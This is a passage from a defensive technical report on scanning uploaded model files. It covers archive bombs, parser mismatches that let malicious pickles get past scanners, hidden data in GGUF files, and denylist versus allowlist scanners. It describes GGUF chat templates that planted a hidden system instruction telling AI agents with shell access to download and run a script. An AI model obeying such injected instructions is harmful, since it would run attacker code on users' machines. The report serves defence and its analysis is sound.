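Ulbrych notes that an archive exploiting the first of the 2026 flaws could write only where the extracting process had permission. If the platform lets that process write only to a new, empty folder, on a machine that holds no passwords or other customers' files, an archive that gets past the filter can do little damage. A failed extraction can also leave some of the archive's members on disk, and they are easy to delete if they are all in that folder.

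Upgrading Python doesn't protect a program that never uses the `data` filter. Keras's `get_file` called Python's extraction function without it and relied on its own path check. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025) explains that the error with overlong paths also let an archive past this check. OSV's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025) warns that users had to upgrade Keras to version 3.12 as well as upgrading Python.

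### Files that expand far beyond their stored size

Compression replaces repetition with short references, so a long run of identical bytes takes up almost no space. DEFLATE, the usual method in ZIP files, can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032, according to *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019). One megabyte in an archive can therefore become about a gigabyte on disk. An extractor without limits keeps writing until it finishes or the disk is full, and a full disk stops every other job that needs to write there. Larson considers this a minor problem for someone whose package installation fails, but a serious one for a package repository, because it can interrupt the service for all users.

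Nesting archives multiplies the expansion factor. The well-known file 42.zip takes up 42,374 bytes. Unpacking only its outer layer produces about 0.6 MB, but unpacking all six layers produces 4.5 million gigabytes. Fifield showed that a 10 MB file can expand to 281 TB in one step, without nesting, if many of its members share the same stored bytes. Python's developers later treated the language's failure to detect such overlaps as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-0450.

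PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, rejects archives that expand more than 50-fold. Larson explains that the limit is this high so that people can publish packages with a lot of data. For a 2 GB upload, the arithmetic is:

- One layer may expand to 2 GB × 50 = 100 GB.
- If that layer consists of another archive, the second layer may expand to 100 GB × 50 = 5 TB.
- A third layer may expand to 250 TB.

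No layer expands more than 50-fold, so a program that checks layers one at a time would accept them all. A platform also needs an absolute cap on the total size across all layers and a limit on the number of layers. The ratio limit is still useful for small files. With only an absolute cap of, say, 20 GB, an attacker could repeatedly fill 20 GB of disk by sending 10 MB. Adding the 50-fold limit means each 10 MB upload can expand to no more than 500 MB. The total also has to allow for simultaneous jobs, since ten uploads of 100 GB each need a terabyte.

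A model platform could probably set a much lower limit on the compression ratio for weights than PyPI does for packages. Trained weights have few patterns that a compression program can use, and PyTorch stores the files inside its checkpoints uncompressed by default. The platform should measure the ratios of its existing uploads before choosing a limit, because some harmless files, such as tensors full of zeros, compress very well.

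An unpacker needs a limit on total size as well as on the size of each file. OpenSSF's sample code allows 1,000 members of up to 100 MiB each, which adds up to about 105 GB. The number of members also needs a limit, because a million empty files add nothing to the total size but each takes up an entry in the filesystem. Unpacking time needs one too. Under CVE-2025-8194, a malformed TAR file could make Python's reader loop forever by sending it back to a point it had already passed.

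### Counting the bytes

An archive records the size of each member, but the uploader controls that number. OpenSSF's guide warns that checking the recorded sizes is unreliable on its own. Its sample code therefore tries to read one byte more than the limit from each member, and stops if it gets that byte.

In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents, which can run commands on a computer, the path to an archive that understated its real size. In 32 of 42 combinations of agent software and model, the extraction exceeded a disk budget of 4 MiB. In 26 of those 32, it did so before the model had read the contents of any file in the archive, and in 17 the agent had already read a list of the files. None of the 33 combinations that extracted the archive set a limit on resources.

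The agents didn't know about the budget, so the experiment measured their default behavior, not whether they obey limits. The experiment is relevant to platforms because the agents used ordinary extraction tools, as a platform's own scripts might. In separate tests without an agent, a cap on the stated size stopped Python's `zipfile` from writing too much, but the common `unzip` program kept writing past it.

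Qin and colleagues then built a gate that counts the bytes an extraction actually produces. Every extraction that went through it stayed within the budget, and agents still completed their task in 25 of 28 cases. The one overrun came from an agent that called an extractor by its full path, bypassing the gate. A platform that counts bytes should also set an operating-system disk quota, which applies to every program the worker runs.

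### Reading members without writing them to disk

Larson's advice to package repositories is to avoid extracting whole archives where they can, since most checks don't require it. PyPI (2025) looks for compression bombs while it processes an upload, before any installer receives the file. A scanner can often do its work by reading members as streams of bytes:

1. Take the next entry and add one to the count of members. Stop if the count is over the limit.
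2. Check the name and type. Refuse links, special files and unsafe names.
3. Open the member for reading and request a fixed amount, such as 1 MB.
4. Add the number of bytes received to the totals for the member and for the whole upload. Stop if either is too high.
5. Pass the block to the scanner and to the program that computes the digest, then discard it and request the next one.

A reader that processes a 10 GB archive member in 1 MB blocks goes through about 10,000 blocks and needs little more than 1 MB of memory at a time. It writes nothing to disk, so the archive's names, links and permissions can't take effect. Any scanner used here must work on blocks and detect patterns that start in one block and end in the next.

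For TAR files, Python's `next()` returns one member at a time, whereas `getmembers()` builds a list of all of them, which could fill the memory. Python also keeps the members it has passed in memory, unless the program turns this off with the `stream` setting, available since version 3.13. `extractfile()` returns an object for reading a member and writes nothing to disk. It also follows links within the archive, so the program has to check a member's type before calling it. A TAR file has no central list of its members, so to reach the last member of a compressed one, the reader has to decompress everything before it. Even skipped members should therefore count towards the limits.

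A ZIP file has a directory at its end, which makes listing its contents much faster. But Python's `zipfile` loads the whole directory when it opens the file. Since each entry takes only 46 bytes plus the name, a 2 GB upload could list some 40 million members and exhaust the memory before the program can count them. To prevent this, a program can check the directory's size, which is in the last record of the file, before loading the directory.

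If an archive contains another archive, the same steps apply to the inner one, with the same running totals. The reader has to start from the end of a ZIP, so an inner ZIP usually needs a temporary copy, which should also count towards the total. A platform can't ban nesting outright, because people upload PyTorch checkpoints, which are ZIP files, inside other archives. A limit of two layers would allow this. To apply the limit, the reader has to recognize inner archives from their bytes rather than their names, because checkpoint names usually end in `.pt` or `.bin`.

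## Identifying a file by its content

The uploader controls a file's name, its extension and any content type, such as "application/zip", that the browser or upload script sends with it. Extensions are ambiguous even when uploaders are honest. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of pickle models on Hugging Face, counted seven extensions as pickle: `.pkl`, `.pickle`, `.joblib`, `.dill`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.bin`. It sorted files by extension alone and acknowledges that this only approximates their content.

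Transformers looks for weights under a few fixed names, such as `model.safetensors` and `pytorch_model.bin`, and chooses a loader based on the name it finds. But once `torch.load` has the file, it identifies the format from the bytes. If the first four don't match those of a ZIP archive, it can still read the file as a bare pickle or as a TAR archive in a layout that PyTorch no longer writes, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a study of ways to evade model scanners. A scanner therefore has to check the contents of a file called `pytorch_model.bin` to determine which of these formats it uses.

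### How common formats begin

Files in most formats start with a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes that programs use to recognize the format. The table shows signatures as letters where the bytes spell something and otherwise in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte.

| Format | How the file begins | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | `PK`, then 03 04 | An end record starting with `PK` 05 06, and a directory that matches the members |
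| TAR | The first member's name, with the letters `ustar` at byte 257 in most versions | A correct checksum in each member's header |
| Pickle, protocol 2 and later | 80, then the protocol number | Instructions that parse one after another up to `STOP` |
| HDF5 | 89, `HDF`, then 0D 0A 1A 0A | A header whose stated end address matches the file's length |
| GGUF | `GGUF`, then a version number | A tensor table that explains the file up to its last byte |
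| Safetensors | No signature, only an 8-byte number for the header's length, then `{` | A readable header, and tensors that exactly fill the rest |

A signature shows little more than which loaders will try to read the file, since anyone can put the letters `GGUF` at the front of something else. The ZIP signature identifies only the container. PyTorch checkpoints, Keras models, NumPy arrays and office documents all start with the same four bytes, so a platform also has to examine the files inside. An HDF5 signature may come at byte 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on instead of at the start, with unrelated data in front of it, and a program that checks only the first eight bytes will miss such a file.

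Pickles in protocols 0 and 1 have no signature. The `PROTO` instruction, which specifies the version, was introduced in protocol 2, and the unpickler will read a file without it. The only way to recognize one of these files is to try parsing it, reading the first byte as an instruction, then its arguments, then the next instruction, to see how far this gets. Python's `pickletools` module can do this without executing the instructions.

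Trying to parse a text file as a pickle can give odd results. Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary file begins with the lines `cat`, `dog` and `mouse`. In pickle, the letter `c` stands for the `GLOBAL` instruction, which is followed by a module and a name, each ending with a line break. The parser therefore reads the first two lines as an instruction to import `dog` from a module called `at`. It then fails at `mouse`, because no pickle instruction begins with a lower-case `m`.

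When a file fails to parse as a pickle, it is safer to judge whatever the parser found before the error than to conclude that the file is not a pickle. That conclusion would be right for the vocabulary file, but it would also clear a file in which a hostile call comes before the error. Under the safer rule, the vocabulary file produces a finding that is easy to dismiss, because Python has no module named `at` and no call follows.

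General tools can help with the first guess. The `file` command on Unix systems uses libmagic, and *MimeLens* (2026) notes that libmagic's rules have accumulated over three decades. Google's Magika uses a small neural network instead. *Magika* (2024) gives an example in which altering a single space in a piece of code changed libmagic's answer. A learned classifier is probably better for text files, which have no signature. But Magika looks at only 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and returns the most probable type. For a checkpoint of several gigabytes, that is weak evidence that no loader will treat the file as a pickle.

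### An identification procedure

A file can be valid in two formats at once. Larson points out that programs recognize a ZIP from its end and an executable from its beginning, so one file can be both. Self-extracting archives have worked this way for decades. A platform should therefore aim for a list of every format in which some loader might accept the file. One way to get it:

1. Read the opening bytes and compare them with the known signatures, including HDF5's at its later positions. Keep every match. Attempt a pickle parse whatever the first bytes are, since a pickle needs no signature. On most other files the attempt fails almost at once and costs next to nothing.
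2. Look for structures at the end. A ZIP's end record takes 22 bytes plus a comment of up to 65,535, so it starts somewhere in the last 65,557 bytes. If there is one, treat the file as a possible ZIP even if it begins like something else.
3. Validate the full structure of each candidate. Follow its offsets, check that they stay within the file, and add up the lengths. If the file is an archive, repeat the procedure for each member, within the limits on size and nesting.
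4. Compare the result with the declared type. A `.safetensors` file that turns out to be a pickle has no innocent explanation worth waiting for. A `.bin` file that turns out to be a ZIP is normal.
5. Run every scanner that covers any of the remaining candidates. Record an error or an "unsupported format" message as no result, never as a clean one.
6. Hold any file that fits no known format, or whose structure is damaged, instead of releasing it.

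This usually requires reading only a small part of the file. For GGUF and safetensors, step 3 needs only the header and the file's length, not the weights. In a current PyTorch checkpoint, the pickle is usually a small member beside gigabytes of raw numbers. PyTorch's older format is harder to scan because it stores several pickles in a row, followed by the numbers. The first pickle holds only an identifying number, so a scanner that stops at the first `STOP` never reaches the pickle that rebuilds the model.

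Scanners differ in how much they depend on a file's name. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, renamed five malicious pickles with endings such as `.txt` and `.py`, or with no ending, and ran three open-source scanners on them. None of the 15 verdicts changed. The three scanners didn't include Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickles. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Picklescan on Hugging Face labelled a malicious pickle "not a pickle" because its name ended in `.skops`, the ending for a scikit-learn model storage format. Protect AI's scanner, which also runs on Hugging Face, detected that pickle.

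Protect AI's detection supports running several scanners, as do test results from Lan and colleagues. Their 170 test files fell into 145 groups, and ModelScan reached no verdict on 78 of these, including 48 malicious ones. The other two scanners flagged all 48, but they also flagged most of the harmless groups they judged (60 of 65 and 50 of 50). Lan and colleagues made all the files themselves and included many harmless pickles with unusual contents, so the false alarm rate on real uploads may well be lower. Still, a second scanner is more useful for filling in a missing verdict than for confirming that a file is harmless.

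### Where a scanner and a loader disagreed

In 2025, researchers reported several cases in which a scanner failed because it read a file differently than the loader did. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes how two of these flaws, both in Picklescan, arose.

In CVE-2025-10155, Picklescan checked a file's extension before its content when choosing a parser. When it received a bare pickle with a common PyTorch extension, such as `.bin` or `.pt`, it started the parser for PyTorch archives, which failed because the file was not an archive. According to JFrog's advisory *XRAY-720936* (2025), Picklescan then returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle parser, which would have found the dangerous call. `torch.load` identified the same file by its content and loaded it. So renaming a malicious file that Picklescan had been catching could get it past the scanner.

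CVE-2025-10156 is a flaw in how Picklescan handled ZIP checksums. A ZIP archive stores a short checksum, called a CRC, for each member so that a reader can detect accidental damage. Python's `zipfile` module raises an error if a checksum is wrong, and Picklescan responded to that error by abandoning its scan of the whole archive. PyTorch's ZIP reader is compiled with these checks turned off, so it loads the archive anyway.

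JFrog reported both flaws on 29 June 2025, and Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September, along with a gap in its denylist. The example in JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) is a public text-embedding model from Jina AI whose checkpoint has a bad checksum but isn't an attack. A platform that rejects every such archive will therefore turn away some honest uploads. JFrog says a scanner should warn about the checksum and continue with the members it can read. A platform can do that and also ask the uploader to save the file again, which normally repairs the checksum.

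The third case is the two nullifAI models, which anyone could download from Hugging Face. Their pickles connected the user's machine to an attacker's server. The security company ReversingLabs found the models and reported them on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face's scan had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs found two things wrong with the files.

The uploader had compressed the models in the 7z format instead of ZIP, which PyTorch uses. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan didn't flag them. The format also prevented `torch.load` from opening them with its default settings, so a victim would first have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs considers the models more of a trial run than a finished attack.

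The pickles inside were also broken, with the hostile instructions first and invalid data soon after. To test the effect, ReversingLabs created a harmless pickle that wrote a small text file, and a copy with one wrong byte just before the end. Picklescan warned about the intact pickle, but for the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous functions. Loading either one still created the text file. Picklescan checked that the pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas the unpickler doesn't check validity before it starts running instructions.

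Hugging Face removed the models in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to also report dangerous functions in broken files. The broken stream was the more serious of the two problems because the standard unpickler would run it without any help from the user.

A year later, an attacker used the old TAR layout. On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a supposed copy of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its `pytorch_model.bin` was a TAR archive, and the pickle inside opened a remote shell for the attacker. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that three days later, after 108 downloads, the scanners on Hugging Face had either found no issue or not yet processed the file. It attributes this to the TAR layout, which it says had probably never been used in an attack before. The layout probably explains the results from the scanners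 that finished, but the unfinished scans are not evidence for or against that explanation.

Step 1 of the procedure would have identified the file as an archive. Step 4 might have flagged it even sooner, because the configuration described a 24-layer model whose weights should have taken up about 300 MB by the report's estimate, and the file was 10.2 KB. PyTorch's restricted unpickler should reject the pickle, but older installations would run it.

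Each of these is a parser mismatch, in which the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. An attacker who finds a mismatch doesn't have to disguise the malicious instructions. In the Qwen2 case, the shell command was in plain text.

Mismatches are hard to rule out for pickle because the format has no official specification. Python comes with three programs that read pickles: a loader written in Python, a faster one in C, and `pickletools`, which only lists the instructions. For *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) generated random valid pickles for a week, gave each one to all three programs, and recorded any disagreement. They found 13 kinds of disagreement, all within the first six minutes, and one more in a shorter run with larger inputs.

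In four of the 14, `pickletools` stopped with an error on a file that at least one of the loaders accepted. One of these errors came from whole numbers written in base 16, which the loaders accepted but `pickletools` could not parse. Such errors matter because every public pickle scanner that Applegate and Kellas know of relies on `pickletools`. Python's developers had fixed three of the four by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. A scanner that holds any file that causes a parsing error would have been safe from all four.

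### Two readings of one ZIP

ZIP has a specification, but it leaves a lot open. The format records each member's name and size twice, in a local header just before the member's data and in the central directory at the end of the file. A final record gives the directory's starting position. A program can read the file from the front using the local headers, or from the back using the directory. In an ordinary ZIP, both methods find the same files. If the local headers and the directory differ, or two members have the same name, the result depends on the program.

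*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how often programs disagree about how to unpack a ZIP file. The researchers built *ZipDiff*, a differential fuzzer, which generates many slightly abnormal files and looks for any that different programs handle differently. It passes each ZIP to 50 parsers in 19 programming languages, each in its own container, and compares the folders they extract. In 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs, the two parsers disagreed about at least one kind of file, according to the paper's appendix. The conference's reviewers repeated the experiment and got the same results.

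"My ZIP isn't your ZIP" sorts the disagreements between ZIP parsers into 14 types, ten of them new. It also shows that an attacker can exploit these disagreements, for example to get an attachment past an email filter or to change a signed Java archive that still passes the signature check. Gmail was among the services that paid a reward for the findings.

The figure of 1,221 is based on files that You and colleagues constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't mean that people's everyday ZIP files unpack differently on different computers. But an attacker can construct such files too. A platform can't solve the problem by choosing a good ZIP library for its scanner, because users' software will almost certainly read some files differently. Larson notes that the parser with the fewest disagreements was one whose programmers had chosen to reject ambiguous archives, even if that meant not opening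 every valid ZIP.

A mismatch of this kind turned up in August 2025 in uv, a popular installer for Python packages. To save time, uv reads a package from the front while it is still downloading. According to Astral, uv's developer, this led to two flaws, tracked together as CVE-2025-54368. First, uv would extract a member that had a local header but no entry in the directory, while programs that start from the directory would skip it. Second, the specification doesn't make clear whether the directory's recorded position counts from the start of the file or from the final record. Python's `zipfile` and uv interpreted this differently, so a file containing two directories could unpack as two different packages.

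In either case, a scanner could approve one set of files while uv installed another, even though the archive's digest was the same. A matching digest proves that two people have the same bytes, but if the archive is ambiguous, they may still extract different files from it.

Version 0.8.6 of uv compares the local headers with the directory and rejects the archive if they don't match. It also reads to the end of the file to make sure no second archive follows. Astral and the maintainers of PyPI found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws through PyPI.

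PyPI decided to deal with the problem at upload, which also protects people whose installers are out of date. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* lists what it now rejects:

- archives with invalid records or framing
- duplicate names, in the local headers or in the directory
- local headers and a directory that list different files
- data after the end of the archive, or more than one final record
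- a wrong position in the extra record that large archives use to find their directory

Before introducing these rules, PyPI's staff tested the 15,000 most downloaded projects. Of these, 13,460 had no issue and eight had one. Larson says the remaining 1,532 published no ZIPs. For four of the eight, the only issue was a file missing from RECORD, the package's own list of its contents. Astral regards the few badly encoded ZIPs in the same set as accidents from repacking. PyPI rejected more uploads after the rules took effect, but Larson saw no major disruption to popular packages.

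The result probably carries over to model platforms, though they should run the same test on their own files first. PyTorch creates checkpoints with its own ZIP-writing code, which pads the local headers so that the numbers line up in memory. The ZIP's central directory doesn't repeat that padding, so a rule requiring byte-for-byte identical headers would reject ordinary checkpoints. Platforms should compare names, sizes and positions instead.

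Large checkpoints also need ZIP64, the extension for archives over 4 GB, which has its own directory records and ambiguities. Python's `zipfile` also failed to check the position given in one of these records, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-8291. Many models are over 4 GB, unlike most Python packages, so a platform should include plenty of ZIP64 files in its test.

### Malformed files that no program opens

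A file can defeat a scanner without being a threat. In March 2026 CERT/CC retracted a warning, VU#976247, about ZIP archives that state a false compression method. Antivirus programs fail to decompress such an archive and so can't examine its contents. CERT/CC had believed that the ordinary tools on Windows and Linux would unpack it, which would have made it a parser mismatch like the others. Further tests showed that 7-Zip, `unzip` and Python's `zipfile` all stop with an error. Only a purpose-built program can recover the contents, so CERT/CC now calls the technique a form of obfuscation rather than a vulnerability. Cisco confirmed that its free scanner ClamAV can't read these files and is treating support for them as a possible improvement.

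That seems the right way to rate severity, because a malformed file does harm only if some program will open it. A platform that finds a strange archive should therefore test it, in isolation, with the loaders its users have. For the same reason, the 7z compression of the nullifAI models deserves less concern than their broken pickles.

The fact that standard loaders can't open a malformed ZIP is a weak argument for releasing it. A model repository can include its own loader, as Python code that the user has to approve. Approving hostile code is dangerous in any case, but when the harmful content is in an archive that scanners can't read, the code can look like a harmless unpacking routine. The platform also can't know every program its users have. PyPI's test suggests that honest people rarely upload malformed ZIPs, so refusing them would block few legitimate uploads.

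### Accounting for every byte

The trojan was in a part of the Mir2k files that no loader reads. A program such as llama.cpp reads the header of a GGUF file, uses it to find the tensors and ignores everything else, so the files loaded without warning.

A platform can find such leftovers by calculating where the model data should end and comparing that with the file's length. Düzgün explains that the model data ends where the data section starts plus the end offset of the farthest tensor. For example, if the section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,600,000,000 bytes into it, the model data ends at byte 5,606,000,000. If the file is 5,618,000,000 bytes long, the format does not account for the last 12 million bytes.

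That is about how much was left over in the first Mir2k file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the size of the program in that file as 11.47 MB, and about half a megabyte of filler followed it. A scanner that looked only at the last few kilobytes would have found only filler. In the second file, the uploader had compressed the program, which removed any signature that an antivirus scanner might recognize. Neither measure affects the sum, which depends on how many bytes there are and not on what they contain.

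The check must allow for a few zeros at the end of the file, because GGUF pads tensors so that each begins at a multiple of some number of bytes, usually 32. A file can specify a different number, so the platform should set a maximum and check that the padding is all zeros. It should also look for gaps before and between the tensors, since Düzgün counts four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden.

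Other formats need their own check that every byte is accounted for. The safetensors loader already does this and rejects a file that its tensors don't fill exactly. For a ZIP, the check must cover any bytes before the first member, between members and after the final record. A pickle may have data after `STOP`. HDF5 is difficult to check because deleted objects can leave unused space in the file, and a platform may have to rewrite the file to remove it.

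Düzgün's scan of the whole Hub on 26 November 2026 suggests that the problem is rare. According to Faisal, 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 million gigabytes of weights in total. The five malicious repositories were about one in 45,000 of these, and only the two Mir2k repositories had a program after the last tensor.

The other three, from an account called timdedid, would have passed any byte count because the harmful part was the chat template, which was in the metadata where a template belongs. If a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction to the conversation. The instruction, which the chat window never showed, was for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

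Looking for templates that try to break out into Python would not have helped either. llama.cpp and similar programs fill in templates with a restricted engine that has no Python behind it, and the timdedid templates used only ordinary conditions and text. A platform has to extract the template and examine what it adds to a conversation. It can compare the template with the original model's, since many GGUF files are conversions of someone else's release. A reviewer then has only a few differing lines to read. These differences don't prove bad intent, because people who convert models sometimes repair a faulty template.

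A byte count also can't detect data hidden in the weights themselves, because every byte still belongs to a tensor. Düzgün mentions research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's numbers, where it hardly affects the model's answers. As with CERT/CC's archives, though, the malware does nothing until another program extracts it. A platform is more likely to find that program, or the template that prompts a user to run it, than the hidden malware.

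Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November and added the harmful templates on the 26th. A byte count at upload would have caught both files, but a template check would have found nothing wrong. Because a GGUF file contains its template, changing the template changes the file's digest. A platform that identifies and scans every file with a new digest would therefore have examined the templates again on the 26th.

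## How scanners inspect a model file without running it

A static scan reads a model file's bytes without loading the model. Most scanners focus on pickle, which remains common even in new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickles in 929 of them, or 9.3%. *PickleBall* found pickles in 44.9% of all popular repositories in March 2025. Older models that people still download probably account for part of the difference.

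### The scan as an algorithm

A pickle scanner reads the same instructions as the unpickler, Python's small stack machine, but never imports or calls anything. It tries to work out every name that the file would import:

1. Find each pickle in the file, including any inside archives.
2. Read the next instruction and its arguments.
3. If the instruction pushes a piece of text, put the text on a simulated stack. Copy the unpickler's use of the memo in the same way.
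4. If the instruction imports something, recover the full name and add it to a list.
5. If the instruction calls something, replace the function and its arguments on the simulated stack with a placeholder for the result.
6. At `STOP`, check whether another pickle follows. Continue to the end of the file.
7. Compare the collected names with the scanner's list and return the most serious finding. If any step failed, return an error and whatever the scan had found by then.

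The scanner needs the simulated stack because of step 4. `GLOBAL` contains the name it imports, as in the earlier example with fractions. Newer pickles usually push the string `fractions`, then the string `Fraction`, and then use `STACK_GLOBAL`, which takes both from the stack. Either string may also come from the memo, where the file stored it much earlier, so a scanner that looked only at the text just before the import could recover the wrong name.

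Pickle can also import by number, using a table in Python's memory that links numbers to names. The table can change while a file loads, so a scanner may not be able to match a number to a name. If it can't, it should report an unknown import. Qin and colleagues made two malicious test files that imported by number. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the company Protect AI, completed both scans and reported nothing.

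Suppose a scan of an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint recovers the first three names in this table, and a scan of a second file recovers the first four:

| Imported name | What it does | On a denylist | On an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Creates a dictionary | No | Yes |
| `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Arranges numbers into a tensor | No | Yes |
| `torch.FloatStorage` | Identifies a block of decimal numbers | No | Yes |
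| `posix.system` | Runs an operating-system command | Yes | No |
| `mylab.layers.GatedBlock` | Creates a layer from a small research library | No | No |

Scanners with either kind of list accept the first file and reject the second, because nothing in a set of weights requires an operating-system command. If a third file imports the invented layer in the last row, a scanner with a denylist accepts it but one with an allowlist rejects it.

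### Denylists

Many attackers use the same few functions. Among the 705,991 models that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, pickles imported `exec` 27 times, `eval` 23 times and `os.system` or `posix.system` 18 times. A short denylist catches all of these, but Python and its machine-learning libraries contain many other functions that can be used to run code. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested scanners on 15 such functions from published research. ModelScan, which relies on a denylist, recognized 7. Picklescan, which combines a denylist with a list of safe names and gives a milder warning for names on neither, recognized 11.

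*PickleBall* tested ModelScan on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files. Five used functions that weren't on its blocklist, three loaded further content that a static scan couldn't inspect, and one had a second pickle after the point where the scanner stopped. When Ali and Case ran Picklescan on the same collection, it missed five.

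Both scanners raised 16 false alarms, which Ali and Case trace to `getattr`. This built-in Python function fetches part of an object by name. Some libraries use it to restore a layer's methods, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in models and saw no malicious use. If a denylist includes `getattr`, nearly all the resulting warnings will be false, but leaving it out gives attackers a way around the other entries.

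CVE-2025-10157 was a flaw in how Picklescan checked imports against its list of dangerous modules. The list included `asyncio`, a standard Python package that can start other programs. But Picklescan looked only for exact matches, so it missed a module inside the package, whose name starts with `asyncio` followed by a dot. According to JFrog, it rated the import "Suspicious" when it should have rated it "Dangerous". Version 0.0.31 fixed the flaw. Scanners can avoid this mistake by comparing names one part at a time, so that an entry for a package covers everything inside it but not an unrelated package with a similar name.

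A platform that withheld every file with the milder warning would have stopped this import, but it would also have withheld many harmless models. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result in the popular repositories they studied. The result was "caution" for 2,998 of them, about a third.

### Allowlists

The security company Trail of Bits develops Fickling, a program that translates pickles into readable code and checks them. Its developers argue in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library. In 2025 they gave Fickling an allowlist for machine-learning models. A name can go on the list only if the imported object cannot:

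- run code or cause other code to run
- read or change parts of other objects
- import further objects or reach ones already in memory
- start another round of deserialization

The second condition excludes `getattr`. Fickling's developers built the list by inspecting the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and adding the harmless imports. In their own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. They made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean files. The clean files also came from Hugging Face, so the 99% figure is probably a better guide to popular models than to unusual ones.

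Other researchers got very different results. In Qin and colleagues' test, Fickling flagged 99.5% of benign models. They blame its default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`. Programs must call a separate function to turn on the machine-learning allowlist, so the two tests seem to have used different lists. Ali and Case report that Fickling flagged all 252 benign models in the *PickleBall* collection but caught only 2 of the 84 malicious files, because it had trouble reading PyTorch archives. A platform that adopts Fickling should check which allowlist is active and test the scanner on ordinary checkpoints as well as bare pickles.

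PyTorch's restricted unpickler also uses an allowlist. In the *PickleBall* test, it blocked every malicious file, but also 95 of the 252 benign models. It loaded all the benign models from 12 of the 16 libraries, where models used only three to five different names per library. It loaded none from the other four, where models used 18 to 63 names per library.

### Allowlists derived from a library

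*PickleBall* addresses this problem by generating a separate allowlist for each library. A program reads the library's source code, starting from the class that represents a complete model:

1. Put the model's class in a queue.
2. Take the next class from the queue. If it has a `__reduce__` method, find the function that the method names for rebuilding the object. Permit files to import and call that function, and add the types of its arguments to the queue.
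3. If the class has no such method, permit files to import the class. Add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty.

The program's policy for each library has separate lists of the names a model file may import and the names it may call as functions. For YOLOv11, a family of image-recognition models, files could import 1,816 names but call only 61 of them. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library. A modified unpickler enforces the policy by replacing any import that isn't on the list with a placeholder, which raises an error only when something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when its file contains unneeded leftovers, such as training settings.

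PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 benign models with unchanged results. Of the 51 that failed, 44 were YOLO models, which failed mainly because their files referred to library classes by inconsistent names. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, before their program could analyze it.

The platform has to know which library a model belongs to, and a dishonest uploader could name the wrong one. A wrong name wouldn't have let through any of the malicious files in this test, since every library's policy blocked all of them. PickleBall enforces its policies during loading, but a platform could instead check a static scan's list of names against the same policy. Without the placeholders, that check would probably block more benign models.

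### Testing JFrog's case for denylists

JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow developers down, delay releases and tempt people to turn the protection off. It prefers a denylist that a research team keeps up to date. JFrog sells a scanning service backed by such a team, but some evidence supports its argument. The language library flair turns off PyTorch's restricted unpickler in its own loading function because its models wouldn't load otherwise. *PickleBall* sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 of them had at least one model that the restricted unpickler would reject. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

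The *PickleBall* collection allows a comparison on the same files. The Picklescan results come from Ali and Case and the others from the original study:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign models stopped, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Picklescan | Denylist, with some safe names | 5 (6.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| PyTorch's restricted unpickler | One allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
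| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

One of the "malicious" files contained no attack, so both denylist scanners did slightly better than the table shows. The number of false alarms also depends on which warnings a study counts. Qin and colleagues report a 28.7% false-alarm rate for Picklescan on a larger collection that includes these files. By subtraction, they must have counted about 95 false alarms among the older benign models, where Ali and Case counted 16. Most likely, Qin and colleagues included the milder warning for unknown names.

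JFrog is right that allowlists stop many more benign models. Its argument about people turning off protection applies mainly to someone loading a model on their own computer, where an unlisted name stops work immediately. A platform can send the file for closer inspection instead, and the uploader has no setting to turn off. Someone will complain if a harmless name is missing from an allowlist, and the platform can then add it, but the platform may not find out that a dangerous name is missing from a denylist until a file has harmed someone. An allowlist is therefore better suited to deciding which files to release automatically, though a denylist is still useful for identifying files that need urgent attention.

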